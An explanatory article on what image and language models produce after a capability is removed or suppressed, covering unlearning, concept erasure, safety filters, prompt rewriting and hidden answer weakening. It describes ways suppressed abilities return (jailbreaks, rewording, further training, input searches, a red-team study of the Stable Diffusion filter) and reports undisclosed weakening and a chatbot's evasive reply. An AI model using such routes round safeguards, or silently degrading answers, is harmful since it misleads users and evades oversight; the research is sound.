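# What an AI Model Should Do in Place of a Removed Capability

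## What can take the place of a removed capability

AI developers sometimes decide that a model should stop doing something it used to do. For example, a person may invoke privacy law to have a company delete their data, a film studio may object to pictures of its characters, and some knowledge of biology or computer intrusion is dangerous if misused. Developers can remove or block such an ability in several ways, but people still ask for it, and the system has to return something. This replacement behaviour may be a vague answer, a refusal, an invented fact or a different model's reply.

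Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, found that studies of machine forgetting most often measure success by whether the model fails to reproduce the original answer. A polite refusal and a confident falsehood can both score well on that measure, but they are very different to a user, and the difference can matter more than the restriction itself. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one safeguard silently weakened answers to people building large AI models. After protests, Anthropic kept the same subject restricted but switched within two days to visibly passing those requests to another model.

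Some replacement is unavoidable because of how language models work. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts so that the model predicts its training text well.

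A diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, starts with random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the user's written description, until a picture remains. It learns to do this by predicting the noise that developers add to captioned pictures during training.

Language models and diffusion models have no built-in way to leave a blank where a capability was removed. The probabilities a language model assigns to the next token always add up to one, so training that makes the true answer less likely makes some other text more likely. A diffusion model that no longer draws a famous cartoon cat still produces a picture, perhaps of an ordinary cat. If the developer does not choose the replacement, it will be an accidental result of the training.

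In a harmless hypothetical example, a novelist named Hanne Driessen asks an AI company to delete her personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The company agrees, and a week later a user asks its chatbot where Driessen grew up and what she has written.

### Removal and suppression

Removing a capability leaves the model unable to use it, however anyone asks, whereas suppressing it stops the model from using it when asked, though the ability may remain. If the company has removed the model's knowledge of Driessen's home town, the model can name the town only by a lucky guess, but if the company has only suppressed that knowledge, rewording the question or asking it in another language might bring it out.

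"Removal" can also refer to data, but removing data guarantees less than removing a capability. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use the word to mean taking items out of the training data and training a new model on the rest. They stress that a model is not a database, so nobody can find Driessen's entry among the weights and delete it. Even a model trained from scratch without certain data may produce something close to them, because models generalise. For example, a model that never saw a particular phone number could still generate it because it has seen many others.

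A company can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping information out of a chatbot's answers while the weights still hold it. Bogen and colleagues think this would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required the data's removal. They add that a GDPR deletion request might not concern outputs at all. Driessen could therefore win her request and find that the chatbot still talks about her, or the chatbot could stop mentioning her while its weights still contain her address.

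Complete removal seems to be rare. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge and classes most methods that adjust the weights against the unwanted data as suppression of behaviour. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by their designers' intent and discusses evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it. When a company says it has "removed" something from a model, the claim is best read as one of suppression until someone has tried hard to recover it and failed.

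### Where developers act

Developers can start shaping what replaces a removed capability as early as the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text out of the data before training, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions. But removing knowledge does not by itself make a model admit ignorance. Given open questions about health, the models sometimes fell into repetitive loops, and one answer about bone cysts repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. They also sometimes gave fluent but false answers, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

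Rathi and Radford then trained the models to decline medical questions. The model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed declined new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. They think the likely reason is that a model can recognise a medical question without knowing medicine, since it only has to separate the kind of text it trained on from the kind it did not. By contrast, a model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

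Filtering probably comes closest to removal, but a model can still acquire the withheld information later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models without text on hazardous biology and found that they could still use such information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Similarly, a chatbot with web search could read Driessen's home town off her publisher's site with nothing about her in its weights. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, withheld viral proteins from models of protein sequences, then restored the lost performance by training on the withheld families. This cost about $80 in computing time for the largest model. In practice, how fully a capability is removed depends on what the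 person trying to restore it can do.

Developers can also change the weights of a finished model. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest; concept erasure is the counterpart for image models, which stops them drawing a chosen object, person or style. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the usual goal of unlearning as making this sum as small as possible:

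forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is a penalty computed on the forget set, the data the model should lose. The retain loss is a penalty computed on the retain set, the data on which the model should stay unchanged. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two losses. The forget loss largely determines what the model does in place of the removed capability. Some methods push the model away from its old answers without giving it new ones. Others scramble the internal activity that a question triggers, or train the model to answer "I don't know". Ren and colleagues also list methods that train the model on deliberately incorrect answers.

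The choice has large effects on how a model answers a question like the one about Driessen. *REDaCT* (2026) compared methods on questions about authors whom a model was supposed to forget. Models trained with three pushing-away methods mostly invented details. On two of the three forget sets, over 92% of their answers that did not leak the original contained fabrications. Training a model explicitly to say "I don't know" was also unreliable, producing refusals on 12.5% to 74.1% of questions, depending on the forget set.

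A trained refusal leaves the ability in the model's weights. Developers train the model to decline a class of requests, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. Maiwald and colleagues note that a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the training) or a few hundred steps of further training can bring the ability back.

Finally, developers can leave the model unchanged and add a safety classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags restricted ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the general release and has extra classifiers, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

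Driessen's case resembles a real episode with ChatGPT. In late 2024 users noticed that the chatbot stopped with an error at a handful of names, among them "David Mayer" and "Guido Scorza". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that the fault affected only the consumer apps. OpenAI's API, through which other software uses its models, produced the names normally, so the block was evidently outside the model. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to delete ChatGPT's data on him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* inferred that OpenAI had dealt with his request by blocklisting his name, which OpenAI has not confirmed. This solution is awkward because, as Bogen and colleagues observe, a filter has to recognise whatever it blocks, so a company that filters out Driessen's name has to keep it on file.

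### What the user gets instead

A generic output is a bland result without the removed element. In a refusal, the model declines the request. A partial answer gives only the permitted part, so someone has to decide what the removal covers. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget Stephen King" could cover the facts of King's life, the books, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. Substitution gives the user something other than what they asked for, such as a false fact, a portrait of another woman instead of Driessen, or another model's answer. Fallback means passing a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. Hidden weakening means deliberately making an answer worse without telling the user.

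| Replacement behaviour | What the user might read | What the user would then believe | What the user could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic output | "Hanne Driessen is a novelist who writes about family life." | There is little to know about her | Search elsewhere, if still curious |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't give details about this person, for privacy reasons." | Somebody has restricted the information | Search elsewhere, or ask the company |
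| Partial answer | A list of her novels, with no mention of her home town | The chatbot overlooked half the question | Ask again about the home town |
| Substitution: false fact | "She grew up in Antwerp." (She did not.) | She grew up in Antwerp | Nothing, since nothing looks wrong |
| Substitution: fallback with a notice | A short answer, and a line naming the model that wrote it | A different model answered, perhaps less well | Check the answer, or try another service |
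| Hidden weakening | A thin answer from a model that could give a full one | The chatbot did its best | Reword the question, without knowing why the answers stay thin |

Several of these can look identical to a user. A vague paragraph about Driessen may come from a model that can't do better or from one that a developer has set to hold back, and the user can't tell which from the reply alone. According to Willison (2026), outsiders learned about the hidden weakening in Fable 5 because a reader drew attention to a passage in Anthropic's 319-page system card.

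### Telling the user

A signal is any notice to the user that a restriction applied. The developer chooses it separately from the replacement behaviour, deciding whether to tell the user, how much to tell, and whether to say why. A signal can accompany a generic output, a refusal, a partial answer, a substitution, or even a false fact, as when a newspaper changes a name and says so. The exception is hidden weakening, which would no longer be hidden if the user were told.

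Fable 5's revised safeguards show that a replacement behaviour and its signal can be combined in different ways, even with the same classifier. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, and a notice names that model. Through the API, the default is a refusal with a reason category that the developer's software can read.

Refusals vary in how much they explain. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which proposes a way to combine unlearning with refusal, includes sample refusals. Most cite copyright, privacy or the law, while one only apologises and declines. Several use the phrase "copyright/privacy", so the user can't tell which of the two applied.

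ChatGPT's block on certain names is an example of a restriction without a proper signal. 404 Media reported that users saw "I'm unable to produce a response" and an error notice, and then the chat ended. The message suggested a malfunction, and people supplied their own explanations. Reddit's conspiracy forum soon had five threads about David Mayer, one of the blocked names. When asked what had happened, ChatGPT replied, "I'm not sure what happened there!", according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*. OpenAI later said that a tool had mistakenly flagged Mayer's name for privacy protection. A model has no evident way to explain a filter that operates outside it, so the software that applies the filter has to supply the signal or pass the information to the model.

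Full candour can compromise someone's privacy. The explanation "Hanne Driessen asked us to delete her data" is honest, but it lets every curious user learn something about Driessen that she may have wanted to keep private. "I can't discuss some personal details" reveals less, though a determined user could still draw conclusions from it.

### Trust, detectability and deception

Any replacement for a removed capability raises the question of whether users can still trust the system once they learn how it treats restricted requests. Fortune (2026) reported that critics of Fable 5's original safeguard thought it undermined a basic expectation that a tool will do what the user asks or say that it won't. A chatbot meets that expectation if it plainly refuses a question about Driessen. If it invents a home town instead, it breaks the expectation, and a user who finds out has reason to doubt its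 other answers too.

Detectability is whether anyone can tell that something is missing. The user sees only the replies, but a researcher may be able to compare versions of the model or examine its weights. Detectability helps a user who wants to know where to look next, but more of it is not always better. Driessen might prefer that the chatbot respond as if it had never been trained on her name, which is roughly what a model retrained without her data would do.

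Under the test of deception, a user is deceived if they come away with a false belief that somebody meant them to have. Philosophy's old distinctions between lying, misleading and withholding are useful in applying this test. Lying, on the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is telling another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. Misleading, as the philosophy index PhilPapers describes it, is telling somebody something true that causes them to infer something false. Withholding is keeping back information one has. It involves no false statement, but the philosopher Joseph Ellin, as summarized in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

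By these definitions, a model that refuses and admits it is restricted withholds Driessen's home town without deceiving anyone. A model that lists her novels and ignores the other half of the question may mislead, even though everything it says is true. The sentence about Antwerp is false, but whether it is a lie depends on whether the beliefs and intentions that count are the model's or those of the people who trained it.

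## Image models: generic pictures, blanked pictures and rewritten requests

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that an image generator usually draws a coherent picture even from a string of random letters. So after a developer erases the cartoon cat Garfield from a model, a request for Garfield might produce an ordinary cat, another cartoon cat, a different animal, or whatever the model draws when it has no description to follow.

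No replacement is obviously correct. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, call the ideal replacement "inherently subjective". They note that the concept of Barack Obama could be replaced with "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", depending on how general the result should be. Their method leaves the decision to whoever runs it. Most researchers studying the question look for the replacement that erases the concept thoroughly while leaving the rest of the model intact, and pay little attention to the person who typed the prompt.

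### Steering away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion, an influential early method, needs only the name of the concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, applied it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. They wanted a new model in which a picture becomes rarer the more it resembles the erased concept:

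new P(x) ∝ old P(x) / [old P(e | x)]^η

Here P(x) is the probability that the model generates picture x, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(e | x) is the probability that the erased concept e describes the picture, and η sets the strength of the erasure. A picture that clearly shows Garfield has a high P(e | x), so dividing by it makes the model unlikely to generate that picture.

Nobody can easily compute these probabilities for a diffusion model. But the model's noise predictions carry the information needed, because they indicate how to change a half-finished picture to make it more probable. Gandikota and colleagues therefore rewrite the goal as a rule about noise:

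new ε(xₜ, e, t) ← old ε(xₜ, t) − η × [old ε(xₜ, e, t) − old ε(xₜ, t)]

The symbol ε stands for a noise prediction and xₜ for the half-finished picture at step t. A prediction that includes e uses a prompt naming the concept, and one without e uses no prompt. The square brackets therefore contain the part of the prediction that comes from the name "Garfield". Normal image generation adds a multiple of this part, whereas the rule subtracts it. A frozen copy of the old model computes the right-hand side, and training adjusts the new model until its predictions match that result.

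In a simplified example with a single number from the noise prediction, suppose the old model predicts 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 for "Garfield", so the name adds 0.3. With η = 1, the new model learns to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 when a user asks for Garfield. With η = 3, it learns to predict 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7. Neither number is the old model's prediction for "cat" or anything else in particular, because the rule specifies only what the new model moves away from.

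*All but One*, a 2023 paper on a rival method, criticises Erased Stable Diffusion for tending to replace erased concepts with completely unrelated ones. Gandikota and colleagues also found that some objects were only partly erased. Some churches, for example, lost their crosses but were otherwise still churches. They erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used an image classifier to identify what each picture showed. On average, it recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2% before erasure, but when churches were the erased object, it still recognised them in 54.2%. Recognition of the objects that had not been erased fell from 78.2% to 63.2%.

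Stronger steering makes the side effects worse. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, raising the steering strength η from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases erased from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a method that steers the model during generation without changing its weights.

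### Mapping a concept to another

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ask "what should be generated instead?" In their method, the developer names a target concept for the model to draw in place of the erased one. (Their paper calls this the "anchor" and uses "target" for the erased concept.) The researchers mapped Grumpy Cat, a real cat famous online for its sour expression, to "cat", Snoopy to "dog", R2D2 to "robot", and Van Gogh's style to painting in general.

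Their training objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

average of wₜ × ‖ε(xₜ, g, t) − ε(xₜ, e, t)‖

In this formula, g is a prompt containing the target concept, such as "photo of a cat", and e is the same prompt with the erased concept in its place, "photo of Garfield". The picture xₜ is now an ordinary cat with noise added, and wₜ is a weight that depends on the step. The double bars measure the distance between the two predictions, which is averaged over many pictures, prompts, steps and samples of noise. Each training update holds the prediction for "cat" fixed and moves only the prediction for "Garfield". Otherwise, training could also reduce the distance by making ordinary cats look more like Garfield.

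In the same example, suppose the model predicts 0.4 for "cat" and 0.5 for "Garfield". Training moves the 0.5 towards 0.4. After enough pictures and training steps, "Garfield on a sofa" produces an ordinary cat on a sofa, and this time the developer has chosen the replacement.

To remove Grumpy Cat from an image model, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats. They generated 1,000 pictures from these prompts, then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the captions. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", they also kept training the model on ordinary cats to protect the word's meaning. The method takes about five minutes per concept.

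They compared this with training that only makes the model worse at drawing the concept, without giving it a target to draw instead. After enough training, that method produced noisy pictures, and it did more damage to related concepts. Naming a target therefore does less damage to the rest of the model, as well as helping the person asking. The exact target mattered less in their test on Grumpy Cat, where "British shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the scientific name for the cat family, both worked well.

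Other methods give the choice to someone or something else:

- *Forget Me Not* (2024) redirects the model to concepts it learned in its original training, so the user does not define a replacement.
- *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) has a chatbot model name the replacement for an object. The instructions prefer the broader category and otherwise ask for something clearly different of the same kind.
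- *TEA* (2026) uses its example prompts only to mark the safe side of a boundary. Its erasure still held when the examples no longer named any substitute.

Chatthee and colleagues add a limit on how far the erased concept may drift. They warn that carelessly erasing Obama could also suppress "person" or "man" and so damage pictures of Will Smith. Their method requires the erased concept to keep a set share of its original similarity to the target. In their example, the target is "professional", and "nurse" might start with a similarity of 0.9 and "street performer" with only 0.4. Keeping 80% would mean staying above 0.72 for "nurse" and 0.32 for "street performer". A single fixed threshold would be too lenient for "nurse" and too strict for "street performer".

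An image model gives a generic output when, for example, it draws an ordinary cat in place of Garfield. A fan sees that the picture is wrong but can't tell whether the developer erased Garfield or the model never learned to draw him. Someone who has never seen Garfield may conclude that he looks like the cat in the picture.

### Which replacement does the least damage

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared possible targets systematically. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. The dogs, for example, were the English springer, Clumber spaniel, English setter, Blenheim spaniel and border collie. They generated 500 pictures of each concept and counted how often an image classifier's top five guesses included the right answer.

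Let G₀(j) be that share for concept j in the original model, and Gₑ(j) the share after the erasure of concept e. The side effect of erasing e on j is then:

Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − Gₑ(j)

If the classifier recognised border collies in 98% of pictures before English springers were erased and in 60% afterwards, Δ would be 38 percentage points. Bui and colleagues treat the concepts as points in a graph, with Δ as the weight of the link from one to another.

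They began by mapping each erased concept to an empty prompt. This mostly damaged similar concepts. Erasing English springers, for example, harmed other dogs, while most unrelated concepts barely changed. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) got worse whichever concept was erased. The original model already drew both poorly, with a recognition rate of about 60%. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the fragile concepts were bell cotes and projectors. Concepts that a model has barely learned seem particularly vulnerable to unrelated erasures.

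Bui and colleagues then kept the erased concept fixed and varied the target. They tried a synonym, two related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but were the least effective at erasing, since a model that redirects "garbage truck" to "waste collection vehicle" will still draw a garbage truck. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In all five groups, the best choice was a close relative that was not a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck.

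Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, automates this choice. It repeatedly searches for the target g that makes the following sum largest, then adjusts the new model to make the sum smaller:

‖new ε(e) − old ε(g)‖² + λ × ‖new ε(g) − old ε(g)‖²

The part before the plus sign, the erasing distance, compares what the new model does for the erased concept with what the old model did for the candidate target. The part after λ, the disturbance, measures how much the editing has changed the candidate. A synonym has a small erasing distance because the old model treated it almost like the erased concept, while an unrelated concept has a small disturbance because the erasure hardly affects it. Searching for a large sum therefore favours close relatives that are not synonyms, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

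The search can also blend several words into one target, so the replacement doesn't need to have a name. When the method erased nudity, its intermediate targets included "model", "drawing" and "toy".

In their main test, Bui and colleagues erased five of ten object classes at once and tried to preserve the other five. The rival methods included Unified Concept Editing, which calculates the new weights directly from a formula, and Adversarial Preservation, an earlier method from the same group. The figures are percentages of pictures, judged by the classifier's top guess.

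| Method | Erased object not recognised | Preserved object recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 22.0 | 78.0 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 95.5 | 41.2 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 100 | 23.4 |
| Concept ablation (Kumari and colleagues) | 98.4 | 44.2 |
| Adversarial Preservation | 98.6 | 55.2 |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 98.1 | 73.6 |

The adaptive method erased slightly less but preserved other objects much better. The classifier's top five guesses included the preserved object in 95.6% of pictures, close to the original model's 97.6%.

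The adaptive method's advantage was smaller or reversed in other tests. On prompts likely to produce nudity, a detector set to a middling threshold found exposed body parts in 1.53% of the adaptive method's pictures and 1.70% of Adversarial Preservation's. At the most sensitive threshold, Adversarial Preservation did better, at 3.64% against 5.06%. For artists' styles, Bui and colleagues used CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. By that measure, Adversarial Preservation erased the styles more fully, scoring 21.57 against 22.44 (lower is better). The adaptive method preserved other styles slightly better, scoring 30.45 against 30.13.

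In *Beyond Fixed Anchors* (October 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also favour close relatives but add a condition. Their ideal target is a "sibling exclusive concept", which shares a parent category with the erased concept, as cats and dogs are both pets, but has clearly different defining features. The shared category should limit damage to related concepts, and the clear difference should stop the erased concept from returning. A Clumber spaniel might not qualify as a target for an English springer, because the two breeds have so much in common.

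An erased concept often returns because of the rest of the prompt. A prompt that describes a typical setting for cars can evoke a car even when the model no longer responds properly to the word. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a language model that fills in missing words, which scored "car" about five times higher in suggestive contexts than in neutral ones. Named characters such as Snoopy showed this effect much less, which fits the researchers' finding that specific characters are easier to erase than general categories. Their system has a language model propose siblings, then ranks them by how strongly such contexts evoke them and how well they fit the scene. The search averages about four seconds per concept.

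A close relative of the removed concept protects the model's other abilities best, but it is also the replacement a user is least likely to notice. Someone who asks for an English springer because they don't know what the breed looks like, and gets a convincing picture of a Clumber spaniel, will get the wrong idea, much as they would from a chatbot's plausible wrong answer. Bui and colleagues' measures don't penalize this, because they count a picture of the wrong breed as a successful erasure.

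Redirecting a request to the broader category is not entirely honest either, because a model asked for a "dog" still has to draw a dog of some breed. But the breed would probably vary from picture to picture, so a user who generates several is more likely to notice the substitution.

### Damage to other requests

Erasure can also fail or spread in ways that a test with the erased name would miss. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts, which they wrote by combining 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". They generated four pictures per prompt and used vision models to check the results.

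The erased concept often still appeared when the prompt was more specific. Models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird". Across all prompts that the erasure should have covered, models altered with the six methods still produced the erased concept 23% to 35% of the time, compared with about 92% before erasure. Erasure worked least well on broad categories. After "vehicle" was erased, 92% to 95% of pictures made from prompts for particular kinds of vehicle still showed one, barely below the original 96%. So the replacement a developer chooses for "vehicle" mostly affects people who use that word.

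Erasure also made the image models worse at drawing concepts that should have survived. The vision models recognised these concepts in 53% to 68% of pictures, down from about 92%, and the concepts closest to the erased one did worst. For example, erasing "blue couch" left all of the models shown in one comparison unable to draw a blue chair.

Saha and colleagues also found that descriptions could move from the erased object to another one. When asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model with couches erased drew two blue potted plants. In another case, a request for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. With benches erased, the model's attention for "wooden" (the internal link between the word and parts of the picture) shifted to the bird. By the CLIP-based check, the remaining object wrongly took on the description in 52% to 61% of pictures, depending on the method.

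Even the unedited model made mistakes like drawing a plant blue in 35% of pictures, so a user who sees a blue plant can't tell whether it comes from a deliberate restriction or an ordinary error.

### Whether the concept is gone or only avoided

A replacement picture is also weak evidence of whether the model can still draw the original. Lu and colleagues distinguish erasure that only steers prompts away from a concept, which they call avoidance, from erasure that destroys the model's knowledge of it. This distinction is close to the one between suppression and removal.

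Researchers tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artists' styles. Some tests searched for unusual inputs that would bring the erased concept back. Others gave the model part of a picture to complete, had it finish a picture that the original model had started, or added extra noise while it generated an image.

After Unified Concept Editing, a classifier detected the erased concept in only 4.4% of pictures made with ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% of those made with the most effective input search. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the concept, kept the rate at 0.6% in both tests. But it did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.2% of its pictures, compared with 75.0% for Unified Concept Editing.

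Passing one test did not guarantee passing another. A method called STEREO scored 0% with ordinary prompts and 6.3% under the same input search. When it took over a picture from the original model after 10 of 50 steps, the concept returned in 21.2% of cases. A claim of removal should therefore rest on several kinds of test.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the erased concept. Models erased with gradient ascent or a related method often drew one consistent alternative, while those erased with two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion drew more varied pictures, closer to what the model draws without a prompt. The replacement can therefore be some evidence of how the erasure works, though Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent alternatives too. Seeing the pattern requires many pictures and preferably a comparison with the original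 model, which users of a commercial service don't have.

### Blanked pictures

Developers can also let the model draw the picture and then withhold it. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that did this in 2022. Its developers did not document the filter, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the steps from its code. CLIP turns the finished picture into a list of numbers, and the filter compares this list with 17 stored lists, each representing a sensitive concept. If the picture is too similar to any of them, the filter replaces it with a black image. Three further "special care" concepts make the filter stricter when a picture resembles one of them.

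A black image is hard to mistake for the picture the user wanted, so it works as a refusal. The user also sees a notice that the filter detected "potential NSFW content" (not safe for work, usually meaning sexual), with a suggestion to try again with a different prompt or random starting point. This explains roughly why the picture was withheld, but even a programmer who reads the code can't see directly which of the 17 concepts triggered the filter, because the code gives them only as numbers.

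The stated reason can also be wrong. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports 4,620 black images, 1.76% of its total, and false alarms for the term "System Clock". *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) describes the filter's false-positive rate as too high for use in its own research, but the filter as suitable for warning users.

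In a forum thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Pedro Ventura reported getting the notice for every prompt, including the tutorial's own "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse". Someone replied that a known fault makes certain graphics cards produce all-green images, so the cause may have been unrelated to the content. Official guidance quoted by the programmer Vicki Boykis (2022) was more careful than the notice, stating only that a black image "may be" the filter's doing. Users who know that a filter exists can at least question it, and those who ran this model themselves could also switch it off, as someone in Ventura's thread did.

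### Rewritten requests

A service can also change the user's prompt before the model receives it, without changing the model or editing its pictures. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2, its image generator at the time, would show a more diverse range of people when a prompt mentioned a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI gave the example "firefighter" and said the technique worked "at the system level", but did not explain how.

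Users found evidence that the service was changing their prompts when they asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and left the sentence unfinished. Some of the signs came back with words such as "black" or "female" on them. The service had probably added these words to the end of the prompt, and the model had treated them as the text of the sign. A user who asked for a firefighter got a picture that matched the request, and nothing in it showed that the model had received a different prompt.

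This differs from erasure, because OpenAI was trying to correct a bias and the model could still draw every kind of firefighter. But the user is in a similar position, because the system changes the request and the result still looks like a direct answer to the original.

DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in October 2023, made rewriting a standard step. ChatGPT expanded short prompts into detailed ones before passing them to the image model. According to OpenAI's system card, the rewriting also enforced OpenAI's rules, for example by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. This can produce the same result as concept ablation without changing the weights. If the rewriting turns "Garfield" into "an orange cartoon cat", the user gets a generic cat even though the model may be able to draw Garfield.

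OpenAI's API returned the rewritten request with the picture, in a field called "revised_prompt". Programmers could compare it with the original to see exactly what had changed, which is much more than a black image reveals. But the changes were not labeled as safety or style changes, and people using an app built on the API saw the new text only if the developer chose to show it.

Google had a more public failure in February 2024. Its Gemini chatbot had begun generating pictures of people, and users posted results such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google paused the feature within weeks of its launch. It said that its tuning to show a range of people had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range, and that the model had also become overcautious and refused some harmless prompts. During the pause, Gemini answered requests for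 pictures of people with a message that Google was working on the feature. Google began restoring it in August 2024, starting with paying users.

The change in the Gemini pictures was easy to spot because many people know roughly what a German soldier looked like in 1943. The same change to a picture of a present-day firefighter would probably have gone unnoticed. Users tend to catch an undisclosed change when it conflicts with something they know, so the complaints a company receives are a poor guide to how often its system alters requests.

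Later services have combined these approaches. OpenAI's March 2025 image generator refused requests to imitate a living artist's style. The image tool in its API still rewrote prompts that year and returned the revised text. Google's Imagen API let developers request a reason code when a filter blocked a picture. In both APIs, the explanation went to the developer, who decided whether to show it to the user.

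No published study appears to examine how people react when they learn that a picture is a replacement or that a service has rewritten their prompt. In a user study by Gandikota and colleagues, 13 participants rated on a five-point scale how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works by the artist averaged 3.85, imitations by the original model 3.21, and pictures from the model with the style erased 1.12. These ratings show that participants could see the style was gone, but they don't measure what participants thought of the replacement pictures. OpenAI's own evaluation of the DALL-E 2 change found that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It measured whether the change worked, but not whether users would have wanted to know about it.

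## Language models that forget and then produce noise or a plausible wrong answer

A language model that has unlearned something still has to produce a next token, much as an image generator with a concept erased still has to draw a picture. If asked where Hanne Driessen grew up, it might keep repeating one word or name a made-up town. The made-up town is the better result by the usual research standard, because a model that had never seen any text about Driessen would probably make one up too.

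### The retrained reference model

That standard is the retrained reference model, a model trained from the start without the forget set. Yoon and colleagues state it formally. Let D be all the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance, so retraining on D without F could produce many slightly different models. An unlearning method succeeds if:

distance(unlearned models, models retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

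The tolerance τ is zero for exact unlearning, which is rarely achievable in a large model. The distance can compare the models' weights or their answers, but the formula does not measure whether those answers are true.

Retraining a large model for every deletion request would cost far too much, so researchers test their unlearning methods on a small scale. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, the de facto testbed. Maini, Feng and colleagues built it for *TOFU* (2024) by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs, because GPT-4 otherwise put most births in the 1970s and filled the book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". Since the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this data.

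The researchers train an existing language model on all 4,000 answers, then use an unlearning method to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They also train a second copy, the reference model, on only the remaining authors. This takes little compute because only the last stage of training has to be repeated.

To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

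R = average P(wrong answer) / P(right answer)

Each P is the probability the model gives to an answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The right answer is a paraphrase, in case the model has memorised only the original wording. The five wrong answers keep the same form but change the facts. For example, the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer changes the genre to romance. If a model gives the right answer an adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones an average of 0.3, R is 0.5. A model that was never trained on text about Montenegro might give 0.4 to the right answer and an average of 0.4 to the wrong ones, so R would be 1.

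A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' sets of ratios. For every value x, it computes the share of each model's ratios that are no larger than x, and finds the largest gap between the two shares. The forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A p-value above 0.05 conventionally counts as a pass, because the test doesn't detect a difference between the models.

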